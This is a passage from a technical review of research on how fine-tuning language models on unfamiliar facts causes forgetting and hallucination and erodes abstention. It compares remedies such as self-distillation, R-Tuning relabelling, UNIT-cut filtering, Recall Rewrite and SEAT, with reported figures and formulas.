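Here η is the learning rate, ū_j is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current predictions for x_j, and the angle brackets are inner products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. The factor before the multiplication sign depends on the answers, and the factor after it depends only on how much the two subjects' keys overlap. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for "Greece" also rises for Milan, and once it exceeds the score for "Italy", the model has forgotten where Milan is. Using a random identifier instead of Bergadena makes the first factor just as large, but the identifier's key should overlap much less with Milan's.

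When the model learns M new facts, these pushes partly cancel. The net push typically grows with the square root of S, where S is M times the average squared overlap. As this predicts, forgetting increases with both the number of facts and the amount of overlap.

Taken literally, though, the formula doesn't match the results. With the similarities in the table as overlaps, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million random identifiers. For 10,000 name-like places, S is at most 10,000, because a cosine can't exceed 1. The million identifiers should therefore do far more damage than the 10,000 names, but they did less (at most 4 points, against 10.3). One possible reason is that all the model's vectors share a component, which would inflate the cosines without causing interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

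### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Interference also suggests a remedy. In self-distillation, an earlier copy of the model serves as the teacher for the model in training. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and continued training on the full mixture with the loss

L = L_task + λ L_distill.

L_task is the ordinary training loss. L_distill is a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. λ sets the weight of L_distill. With λ = 1, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training.

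Methods that limit changes to the weights themselves left held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position was also enough, whereas applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. This is consistent with the harm coming from a few rival answers gaining score. A simpler option for developers who don't need the new facts is to update only the attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues did this with the small model, it learned the question format and just 1% of the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy stayed at 93%.

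The effect is smaller on ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, held-out accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak with standard training and 1.7 points below it with self-distillation. Compared with the starting model, standard training lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. The test had 229 questions, so each counted for about 0.4 points.

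A related method gave mixed results on medical data. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions from MedMCQA. The model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Using the original model as a teacher on Wikipedia passages raised it to 51.6%. The same method recovered almost none of the loss on Qwen2.5 7B, whose score fell from 33.0% to 23.3% after fine-tuning and reached only 23.7% with the teacher.

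Much of that fall came from the form of the replies rather than from forgetting. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that Llama got right before the medical training and wrong after it. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the reply's form, such as excess length, which an exact-match test marks as wrong. With four solved examples in the prompt, Llama got 90% of the 300 right again. The medical training answers consisted of an option and an explanation, so long replies to trivia questions are not surprising. The Wikidata experiments trained and tested models in the same short format, so this artefact is less likely there. Even so, a wrong answer there need not mean that the model has lost the fact. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may only block its retrieval.

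### Which facts and tasks suffer most

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined which questions a model answers less accurately after training on unfamiliar facts. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university, and gave Qwen2.5 1.5B further pretraining on biographies of 2,000 of them. Half of these 2,000 people supplied the known training items, and the other half supplied the test questions. The 1,000 people left out of the pretraining supplied the unknown items.

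When all the training questions about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell much less, since the training set still had known items for each. On real Wikidata questions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to an average of 16.4%. Repeating the experiment with real facts gave the same pattern.

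The share of unknown items in the whole training set predicted the harm poorly. A small number of unknown items did serious damage if they were the only items of their kind, but far less if the training set also contained known items of the same kind. A medical corpus that is almost entirely familiar to a model could therefore still cause harm if, for example, all its questions about one class of drug were unfamiliar.

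Dang and colleagues also trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as deciding whether someone's birth year is odd. Accuracy on the trained task fell by 25.6 points on average. It fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning (whether the year is even), and by only 6.7 points on questions that asked the same thing in different words. The damage therefore spread mainly through shared wording. This broadly agrees with the interference explanation, although Kaplan and colleagues varied the names and kept the question the same.

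One of their measurements, however, suggests that training changed the model's behaviour rather than erasing its knowledge. As the share of unknown facts about an attribute rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name (attention here is the weight that the network gives to each earlier token). If every birth-year question in training concerns a stranger, the name at first doesn't help with the answer, and the model can ignore it and make the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe. If the set also includes known people, ignoring the name leads to wrong answers about them. When Dang and colleagues saved some known facts for the end of training, attention to names recovered and so did much of the lost accuracy, even on an attribute that those facts didn't cover. That recovery would be hard to explain if training had erased the old answers.

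Random identifiers don't rule out this narrower kind of guessing. A model can easily tell Loc_fcfb46ee from Milan, so it could learn to guess when it sees a random identifier and still look up facts about real places.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the codes of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, in which mitochondrion is GO:0005739. They held back another 400 terms. Before training, the model had 43 of the 800 codes right. Over 20 epochs, it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once. The risk of such an error was about a tenth as high for terms in the training set as for held-back terms (hazard ratio 0.10, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.32).

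Forty-three codes is a small sample, and a code counts as lost even if the model later recovered it. The experiment also had no comparison run on known codes alone, so the losses could come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the unfamiliar codes. Still, the model got worse at facts from the same vocabulary it was being trained on, even though every training answer was correct.

### From forgotten facts to missing abstentions

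Kaplan and colleagues make a good case against the idea that models forget known facts because they acquire a general habit of answering, but they did not test whether such a habit forms. Their test questions are about places the model knew, where the right response is to name the country, so a model that always answers and one that abstains only when it is ignorant could get identical scores. Telling them apart would require asking about unfamiliar places that were not in the training set and counting the abstentions, which they did not do. Gekhman and colleagues did count abstentions on a test that included unknown questions, and the model trained on half known and half unknown items never abstained. But they gave no such count for the starting model or for one trained on known facts alone, so the unfamiliar items may not be the cause.

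The success of self-distillation is also weak evidence about abstention, because the teacher has already been trained for an epoch on questions that all have definite answers. If the model stopped abstaining during that epoch, the penalty would keep it from abstaining later.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared abstentions by models trained on familiar claims with abstentions by models trained on unfamiliar ones. They started from Qwen3 4B Base and the opening exchanges of OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers. An OpenAI model split each response into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model then answered every question twice. The researchers counted a claim as known if at least two of its five questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.

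Becker and colleagues then built three training sets with the same prompts. Each had 1,777 examples with an answer and 302 with an abstention. The sets were planned to differ only in how many of the factual claims in the answers were known, which was 100%, 50% or 0%. They asked the model trained on each set for short biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims abstained on 214 of them, the 50% model on 13 and the 0% model on 4. On 500 more varied topics, many without a Wikipedia page, the models abstained on 97, 45 and 22, respectively.

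All three models were trained on the same number of abstentions, so the unfamiliar claims must have cancelled most of the abstentions' effect. The blind-guess formula predicts this, because the abstentions were on prompts where too little known material remained for an answer, and the unfamiliar claims added many examples of answering without the facts.

This evidence supports the unfamiliarity claim much more directly than any count of forgotten facts does. But it comes from one model and one dataset, and the answers also differed somewhat in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the all-known set and 12.6 in the all-unknown set. It also leaves the creation claim untested, because testing it would require a training set that contains no abstentions and in which the model knows every answer.

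Becker and colleagues also tested a model trained on the original OASST1 responses. It abstained on just 4 of the 500 biographies. It abstained far more often on questions that nobody could answer, including 57% of those with a false premise, 44% of those about invented concepts, and 51% of those in which a made-up word had replaced a noun. It also abstained on between 12% and 24% of the answerable questions in the same tests. A model can therefore write confidently about nearly every obscure person and still abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions, so its behavior on unfamiliar facts poorly predicts its behavior on questions that have no answer.

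## Experiments that change the target answer for unfamiliar questions

An experimenter can also keep the same questions and change only the target answers. If a model learns to guess because the unfamiliar questions in its training data have definite answers as targets, changing those targets to "I don't know" should teach it to abstain. Kang and colleagues tested this prediction of their blind-guess formula on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta.

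### From B and C to "I don't know"

The first test used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, and did not involve abstention. A question counted as unfamiliar if Llama, after seeing a few solved examples, gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. Half of the training items were familiar and half unfamiliar. In one version of the training set, the target answers were split evenly among A, B, C and D. In the other, the familiar items kept that even split, but the targets for the unfamiliar items were half B and half C.

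On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. The second model had learned which targets went with unfamiliar questions. If it had learned only how common each letter was, its probabilities would have approached the letters' shares of its whole training set, which were 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D.

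Kang and colleagues then turned to TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer. They drew 12 answers to each question from the starting model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They trained three models on the same questions:

- The first model's targets were the true answers throughout.
- The second model's targets were "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and the true answers for the rest.
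- The third model's training set had as many "I don't know" targets as the second's, but spread at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions.

As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more and more wrong answers, and the second abstained more and more. The third model's mix of answers and abstentions didn't change with familiarity.

To see why, suppose a hypothetical training set has 1,000 questions, 400 of them unfamiliar. The second model is trained on 400 abstentions, all on questions it can't answer. If those abstentions were instead assigned at random, about 160 would fall on unfamiliar questions and 240 on familiar ones. Nothing about a question would then predict whether its target is an abstention, so the best the model could do is abstain 40% of the time on every question. It would decline to answer 40% of the questions it knows and still guess on 60% of those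 it doesn't. This matches what the blind-guess formula implies about placement.

The pattern also held in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues first trained the models to abstain some of the time, so that there would be abstentions to score. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more if abstentions were penalized as much as wrong answers, and abstained more if abstentions were not penalized.

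### What relabelling costs

Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling on their training set of half known and half unknown Wikidata facts, replacing every unknown answer with "I don't know". With early stopping, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the second figure covers only the questions that the model chose to answer, which were 58.7% of the test. As shares of all test questions, the results look like this:

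| Targets of the unknown items | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling reduced correct answers by 6.7 points and wrong answers by 34.6 points. The net effect is good if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is surely true for questions about drug doses. But the model trained on relabelled data would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

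The relabelled model was fairly good at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. It answered 36% of all questions correctly, while the original model would have answered about 25% correctly if it had abstained on 41.3% of them at random. Still, the relabelled model lost roughly one in six of the correct answers that the original targets would have produced.

Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 epochs, whereas it fell by more than four points with the original data. One likely reason is that the relabelled items contain no new facts that could interfere with old ones. Gekhman and colleagues did not test randomly placed labels, so Kang and colleagues' third model remains the better evidence about the effect of placement.

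### R-Tuning and how to pick the questions

R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, already relabelled training questions, as Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. The model answers each training question once. The target remains an answer for questions it gets right and becomes an abstention for questions it gets wrong.

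This requires a correct answer for every question. A variant called R-Tuning-U does without them by sampling several answers and measuring how much they vary. If answer u appears c(u) times among M samples, the estimated entropy is

E = −Σ (c(u)/M) log(c(u)/M), summed over the different answers.

The half of the questions with the highest entropy get abstentions as targets. The entropy formula can overstate uncertainty because it treats different wordings as different answers. If a model says "Paris is France's capital" five times and "The capital of France is Paris" five times, its entropy is log 2, or 0.69, even though both sentences give the same answer. Tjandra and colleagues group the samples by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which gives 0 in this example. They report up to 30.1% less hallucination than with either version of R-Tuning for sentence-length answers, and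 up to 8.7% less for short ones.

Neither kind of entropy detects when a model is consistently wrong. If all ten samples give the same false answer, the entropy is 0, and Tjandra and colleagues' method keeps that answer as the training target.

They also object to judging such models by accuracy on answered questions alone. A model that answers all 2,500 questions in a test and gets 70% right has the same accuracy as one that answers ten and gets seven right. Their alternative is the accuracy-engagement distance. For D questions, of which the model gets C right and I wrong, it is

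AED = √{[I² + (D − C)²] / (2D²)}.

A perfect model has a distance of 0, and lower is better. The two models in the example have distances of 0.30 and 0.71. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, relabelling reduced the distance from 0.57 to 0.48 with early stopping.

On this measure, a model that never answers scores 0.71, about the same as one that answers every question and gets 29% right. A model that always answers but is less accurate than that therefore scores worse than one that never answers.

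### Relabel, filter or rewrite

Relabelling works well when the answer is a single fact. A longer answer usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" also removes the facts it knows. A developer can instead filter out the unfamiliar claims or rewrite the answer based on what the model knows.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. Their method, UNIT-cut, splits each training answer into single claims and estimates how uncertain the starting model is about each. For every token in a claim, it takes the model's likely alternatives and measures how much of their probability goes to words that keep the claim's meaning. UNIT-cut then drops the most uncertain quarter of claims, and another language model joins the rest into a fluent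 answer.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. In some runs they added LIMA, a small general instruction set. They measured the share of claims that were true in 500 biographies and in descriptions of 500 other entities. Filtering raised that share in all 32 comparisons. When the models were trained on all of LFRQA, filtering raised it from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama's biographies and from 49.6% to 54.4% for Qwen's.

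Training Llama on more specialist data made its biographies more accurate only after the least certain claims were filtered out. As the portion of LFRQA used for training grew from 10% to 100%, the share of claims that were true fell from 56.5% to 50.2% without filtering, but rose from 59.7% to 70.5% with it.

The answers often lost detail. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which of two answers was more informative, ignoring whether they were true. Llama's score fell in all 16 comparisons, and Qwen's in five of 16. To avoid this loss, they also tried UNIT-ref, which keeps the original answer and adds a list of claims marked as uncertain. The lists matched the model's measured uncertainty reasonably well but were poor at finding errors, so a user who checked only the flagged claims would miss many mistakes. Their balanced accuracy in separating wrong claims from right ones was 50.5% to 55.4%,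 where 50% is chance. Even the best possible threshold on the uncertainty score reached only 57% to 66%.

Becker and colleagues compared filtering with several kinds of rewriting, again using Qwen3 4B Base and OASST1. One method replaces the original answers to factual questions with the base model's own. Another fact-checks the base model's answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims. A third, Recall Rewrite, starts from the original answer and removes the claims that the base model can't recall consistently, using the test of five questions per claim. If too little remains, the rewriting model replaces the answer with an abstention.

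For example, one original answer correctly states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten attempts, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's mass and energy combined, so Recall Rewrite deletes that sentence and keeps the rest of the answer. Another original answer correctly attributes a lyric to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed it to U2 every time, so the new target is an abstention.

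The results on 500 biographies were:

| Training targets | Abstentions | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Own answers after fact-checking | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Filtered answers (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Filtering made the biographies more accurate and barely reduced the number of supported claims, but the model still wrote a biography for nearly everybody. Removing unfamiliar claims evidently isn't enough to make a base model abstain, since it may never have learned to. The Recall Rewrite training set had 302 abstentions among its 3,467 examples. When Becker and colleagues cut the abstentions to 100, with the same claim filter, the model abstained on only 66 biographies.

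Most of Recall Rewrite's 252 abstentions were justified. The model trained on the original answers wrote biographies for 248 of the same people. In 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true, and only one of the 248 was mostly correct. When both models wrote a biography, Recall Rewrite's still averaged 8.0 false claims and 10.3 true ones, compared with 15.6 false and 14.7 true for the other model's.

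FActScore, the average share of supported claims per biography, rose from 34.1 to 76.4. This exaggerates the improvement because Becker and colleagues count each abstention as fully supported, so a model that refused to write any biographies would score 100.

The model trained on the original answers abstained on about half of the unanswerable questions. Recall Rewrite raised that share to 64% for false premises, 66% for invented concepts and 79% for made-up nouns. The published precision implies that it also roughly doubled the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained, to 23%, 27% and 47% in the same three tests. Some of those may be questions the model couldn't have answered anyway.

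Other abstentions were mistakes, and they show again that it matters which training examples contain abstentions. In seven examples, the rewriting model substituted an abstention although no claim had been removed. The training set also included abstentions on requests such as telling a funny joke. The trained model then declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.

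Kang and colleagues avoided rewriting long answers by using reinforcement learning, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A reward model trained on 10,000 scored examples estimated these rewards. If those examples come from a stronger model, they contain many true facts that are unfamiliar to the reward model, and it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. So Kang and colleagues trained another reward model on answers from Llama 2 7B itself, whose unfamiliar claims are mostly false. With supervised fine-tuning alone, 47% of the facts in biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For summaries of books and films, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

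### A blurred boundary

All these methods depend on sorting what a model knows from what it doesn't, and many facts fall in between. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 40% of the questions were maybe known or weakly known. R-Tuning sorts such questions partly by chance because it uses a single attempt at each, so two questions that the model knows equally well can end up with opposite targets.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these borderline items in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probe draws a boundary between the two groups, and the distance of a question with activations x from that boundary is

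d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. They kept the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary and relabelled those on the "unknown" side.

Each model's score combined how well it answered questions the starting model knew with how well it abstained on the others. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B scored 77.6 when trained on the quarter of the data farthest from the probe's boundary, 74.6 on a middle quarter and 73.2 on the nearest. The probe supplied the labels and did little better than chance near the boundary, so the nearest quarter probably had many wrong labels.

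The gain over simpler methods was modest. Plain R-Tuning scored 75.0, and a version that kept only questions the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times scored 76.2. Simply telling the model to abstain when unsure scored 63.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from relabelling itself, even with noisy labels. Discarding too much data lowered the score, which fell to 68.1 when An and colleagues kept only the farthest 6.25%.

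### Errors that look like knowledge

Cleaner labels don't help much if the model has no internal sign that it is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated two kinds of wrong answer. One is a guess unconnected to the person's name, as when a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland. The other comes from a strong but misleading association with the name, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

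Cheang and colleagues separated errors associated with the subject from unassociated ones by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave 7,381 unassociated wrong answers and 1,406 associated ones. Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects and made up about 29% of all errors in the most popular group.

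They then trained the model on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 abstentions, placing the abstentions on one kind of error at a time:

| Abstentions placed on | Abstained on unassociated errors | Abstained on associated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% |

The model in the first row also abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, slightly more often than on the associated errors. It had therefore not learned to distinguish those errors from what it knew. Training directly on associated errors barely helped. Each test group had only 200 questions, but the gap between 82% and 28% is far too large to be due to chance.

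This is a serious limit for specialist models, because a medical model is likely to have many strong associations between common drugs and diseases. Abstention training may work on questions about an obscure syndrome but fail when the model has learned the wrong dose for a familiar drug.

Transfer to questions without an answer looks better. An and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with R-Tuning on TriviaQA, and it then abstained on 98.3% of questions about synthetic entities, 91.8% of those with false premises and 98.1% of inherently unanswerable ones. The starting model, when only told to abstain if unsure, abstained on 78.4%, 49.8% and 50.9%, respectively. For Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning raised abstention from 62.4% to 67.5% on false premises and from 74.4% to 82.6% on inherently unanswerable questions, but lowered it from 85.9% to 78.2% on synthetic entities.

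Training on unfamiliar facts can therefore change how at least some models respond to questions that have no answer. But these three tests counted abstentions only on unanswerable questions, so a model that always abstains would score 100%. On Natural Questions, Llama's score for answering what it knew fell from 61.4 to 47.0 after R-Tuning, so some of its improvement on unanswerable questions probably comes from a general reluctance to answer.

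## Abstention before and after fine-tuning, with and without rehearsal

The claim that fine-tuning erases abstention can only be tested on a model that already abstains, and models trained by supervised fine-tuning alone often don't. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model with a copy released after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, it abstained on 9 of 500 biographies. It abstained on 200 after preference optimization, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies, and on 229 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A developer who builds a specialist model from a finished chat model therefore starts with abstention behaviour that further training could remove.

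Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Make It Up*, tested most directly whether fine-tuning removes it. The results below come from their April 2026 revision unless otherwise noted. They started from two chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and fine-tuned each on three sets of new facts:

- PISTOL has 400 questions about 20 invented contracts between made-up companies.
- TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors.
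- The third set covers real news events that happened after both models' training data ended.

Every fine-tuning question had a definite answer. One PISTOL question asks for the address of Wnzatj SAS in its contract with Jzrcws SA. Before fine-tuning, Llama replied that it had no information about such a contract and that the companies appeared to be fictional. The training target was "941 Tncnje Way".

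The main test had 187 questions about things GPT-4 made up, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Twenty people judged the replies. To count as a valid abstention, a reply had to say clearly that the model didn't know and refer to what the question asked, so a bare "I don't know" could fail.

Shen and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights with several alternatives, including their own method, SEAT. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old behaviour. CLoRA is a form of low-rank adaptation that limits how much the old outputs change.

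| Training method | Valid abstentions on the 187 questions |
| --- | --- |
| All weights | 0% in all six cases |
| Low-rank adaptation | 0–15% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, CLoRA, R-Tuning | Below 20% |
| Rehearsal, Llama | 49–81% |
| Rehearsal, Qwen | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–100% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, neither model gave any valid abstentions, whichever set of facts it had learned. When asked for the warranty period in a contract it had never seen, the fine-tuned Llama answered "5".

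Shen and colleagues checked that the starting models abstained on the 187 questions but give no rate. It was probably close to 100%, because SEAT works by keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour, and models trained with it still abstained on at least 95% of the questions. Some of the questions are odd tests of honesty, such as one asking for the rules of an imaginary sport, which a user might intend as an invitation to invent some. This can't explain the fall in abstention after fine-tuning, because the starting models received the same questions.

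R-Tuning's low score may partly be due to how the judges scored answers. The version in this comparison adds an expression of uncertainty after an answer, and the judges counted speculative answers as failures.

### Rehearsal with abstentions

Rehearsal often means replaying data from an earlier stage of training. Here the replayed items were real and synthetic questions that the starting models had not encountered, each with an abstention as the target. The experiment therefore also tests adding unanswerable questions to a corpus that otherwise contains only answered ones. The replay ratio was 1.0, which presumably means one abstention for every new fact.

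That is a large share, yet the models still lost about a fifth to about half of their abstentions. Llama kept about 80% after PISTOL but fewer than half after TOFU. TOFU is ten times as large as PISTOL, and its fictional authors have ordinary names, while PISTOL's companies are named with random strings of letters. Either difference may have affected the result. If the replayed abstentions were stock phrases, the rule against generic replies may also have lowered the scores.

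More seriously, Shen and colleagues report a check for over-abstention only for SEAT. Another experiment shows why rehearsal needs one too. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary question sets, including HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and MedMCQA. They then gave it five tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. One of their measures is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, which is zero both for a model that never abstains and for one that always does.

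Without rehearsal, the gap averaged 31 points after training on HotpotQA and 35 after MedMCQA. With a small portion of "I don't know" items mixed into the training data, it shrank to 6 and 8 points. Yet on FalseQA, a test of false premises, the F1 score rose from 56.5% to 67.1% after HotpotQA. (F1 here is the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall.)

The higher F1 score is misleading. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions,

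F1 = 2r / (1 + r + a),

where r is abstention recall and a is the over-abstention rate. If a model abstains on everything, r and a are both 1 and F1 is 66.7%. Assuming that FalseQA was balanced in this way, an F1 of 67.1% and a gap of 2.3 points imply that the model abstained on about 99% of unanswerable questions and 97% of answerable ones. Without rehearsal, the same calculation gives about 50% and 26%.

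The model with rehearsal nevertheless scored 29.2% on HotpotQA, compared with 30.7% without it. It evidently still answered questions like those in its specialist training set while abstaining on almost everything in FalseQA. It had probably learned to tell the two kinds of training item apart by style. A developer who looked only at specialist accuracy and abstention recall would consider this model a success.

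These runs also show that fine-tuning on answerable questions doesn't always reduce abstention to zero. After ordinary fine-tuning on HotpotQA, the model still abstained on about half of the false-premise questions. Shi, Wang and colleagues plot a substantial fall in abstention during training, but the size of the overall drop is less clear because their main comparison doesn't include the starting model.

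### How SEAT keeps the habit

SEAT, short for Sparse Entity-aware Tuning, makes two changes to ordinary fine-tuning. The steps are:

1. Choose a small part of the model's weights at random and freeze the rest. Freezing 80% worked best for Llama.
2. Copy each training item and replace its subject with an invented one of the same type. A question about one made-up company becomes a question about another, and the rest of the text stays the same.
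3. Train on the original items as usual, and penalize the model when its token probabilities on the altered copies move away from those of the starting model.

The loss is

L = L_FT + γ L_KL,

where L_FT is the ordinary training loss and L_KL is the average KL divergence between the starting model's predictions and the new model's on the altered copies. Shen and colleagues set the weight γ to 1.

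Suppose the model is learning the delivery address in one contract. The question in the altered copy is about a company that doesn't exist, and the starting model's most probable reply is an apology for having no information. Training penalizes the model for losing that reply while it learns the real address. The self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect stored facts also compares the model with an earlier version of itself, but without invented subjects.

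The altered copies in SEAT are in effect unanswerable examples, so SEAT doesn't show that training data without such examples can be harmless. The starting model generates the abstentions for these copies, so nobody has to write them.

Both changes contributed. For Llama trained on PISTOL, the results were:

| Weights updated | Penalty on altered copies | Valid abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | No | 0% |
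| All | Yes | 63.0% |
| Random subset | No | 80.6% |
| Random subset | Yes | 95.4% |

Updating fewer weights was enough by itself to preserve most of the habit of abstaining. Without the penalty, the choice of weights also mattered, and freezing those most important for abstention gave 90.5%. With the penalty, the three ways of choosing weights gave between 94.1% and 95.4%, a difference of two or three questions out of 187.

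Updating fewer weights seems to protect abstention less when the test questions resemble the training data. The 2025 version of the paper scored replies by their similarity to reference abstentions. The practical maximum was about 0.65, and scores below 0.5 usually meant the model had made something up. After training on PISTOL with SEAT, Llama scored 0.60 on TOFU questions, but it scored 0.42 when the penalty used the original items instead of altered ones. In the revised paper, human judges found that SEAT models trained on one invented dataset and tested on the other abstained validly on 91% to 96% of questions.

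To check for over-abstention, Shen and colleagues asked the SEAT models well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The models recalled 99.1% correctly on average. This rules out blanket abstention, but the questions are so easy that a model could answer them and still decline many harder questions it knows the answers to. Llama's score on TriviaQA, a more useful sign, rose from 51.0% to 57.6% after SEAT training on PISTOL. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell slightly, from 76.3% to 74.3%.

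SEAT suits facts about a named person or company. A medical exam question about an unnamed 54-year-old with chest pain has no obvious subject to swap, and changing the symptoms could change the correct answer.

### Drift inside the model

Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activations away from the region associated with abstention. They recorded Llama's activations on well-known facts and unfamiliar questions, then plotted them along a few directions chosen from its activations on the 187 made-up questions. Before fine-tuning, the well-known facts and unfamiliar questions formed separate groups. After ordinary fine-tuning on PISTOL, unfamiliar TOFU questions overlapped with the well-known facts, but the groups stayed separate after SEAT.

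They also varied the share of frozen weights. When more weights were frozen, activations on unseen questions moved less, while activations on the training questions still moved substantially. SEAT barely moved activations on unseen questions along a direction associated with abstention. These measurements fit the explanation, but they come from one model trained on one dataset, and they don't show that the movement causes the loss of abstention.

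The paper also gives a mathematical bound. Let R(θ) be the activations at some layer for a given input when the model has weights θ. One training step with learning rate η changes the weights to θ′. Then

‖R(θ′) − R(θ)‖ ≤ η K ‖M∇L‖ ≤ η K ‖∇L‖.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, M sets the gradient to zero for frozen weights, and K is the greatest rate at which the activations can change as the weights change. The middle expression is the limit for sparse training and the last one is the limit for ordinary training. Since setting parts of a gradient to zero can't make it longer, the sparse limit is never higher than the ordinary one.

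The comparison assumes equal learning rates, but Shen and colleagues used different ones. SEAT's rate was twice that of ordinary fine-tuning for Llama and three times that for Qwen. If SEAT updates a random fifth of the weights and the gradient is spread evenly over all the weights, the remaining gradient is √0.2, or about 0.45, times as long as the full one. With the higher learning rates, the bound would then allow SEAT 0.89 times as much drift per step as ordinary fine-tuning for Llama, but 1.34 times as much for Qwen.

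The bound is also a worst case for a single step, so it doesn't show how far the activations actually move. It counts movement in every direction equally, including directions unrelated to abstention. Shen and colleagues say they don't offer a formal guarantee. The measured drift and the ablations are better evidence that sparse training helps.

Shi, Wang and colleagues concluded instead that a model fine-tuned on HotpotQA can still recognize unanswerable questions but no longer expresses this in its replies. They trained probes on the starting model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions, and the same probes still worked well after fine-tuning.

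The two findings can both be right. A plot along a few directions can show two groups overlapping even though they differ along another direction, which a probe is trained to find. The experiments also used different training data and kinds of question. False premises might be recognizable from their content alone, whereas unfamiliar authors look much like real ones.

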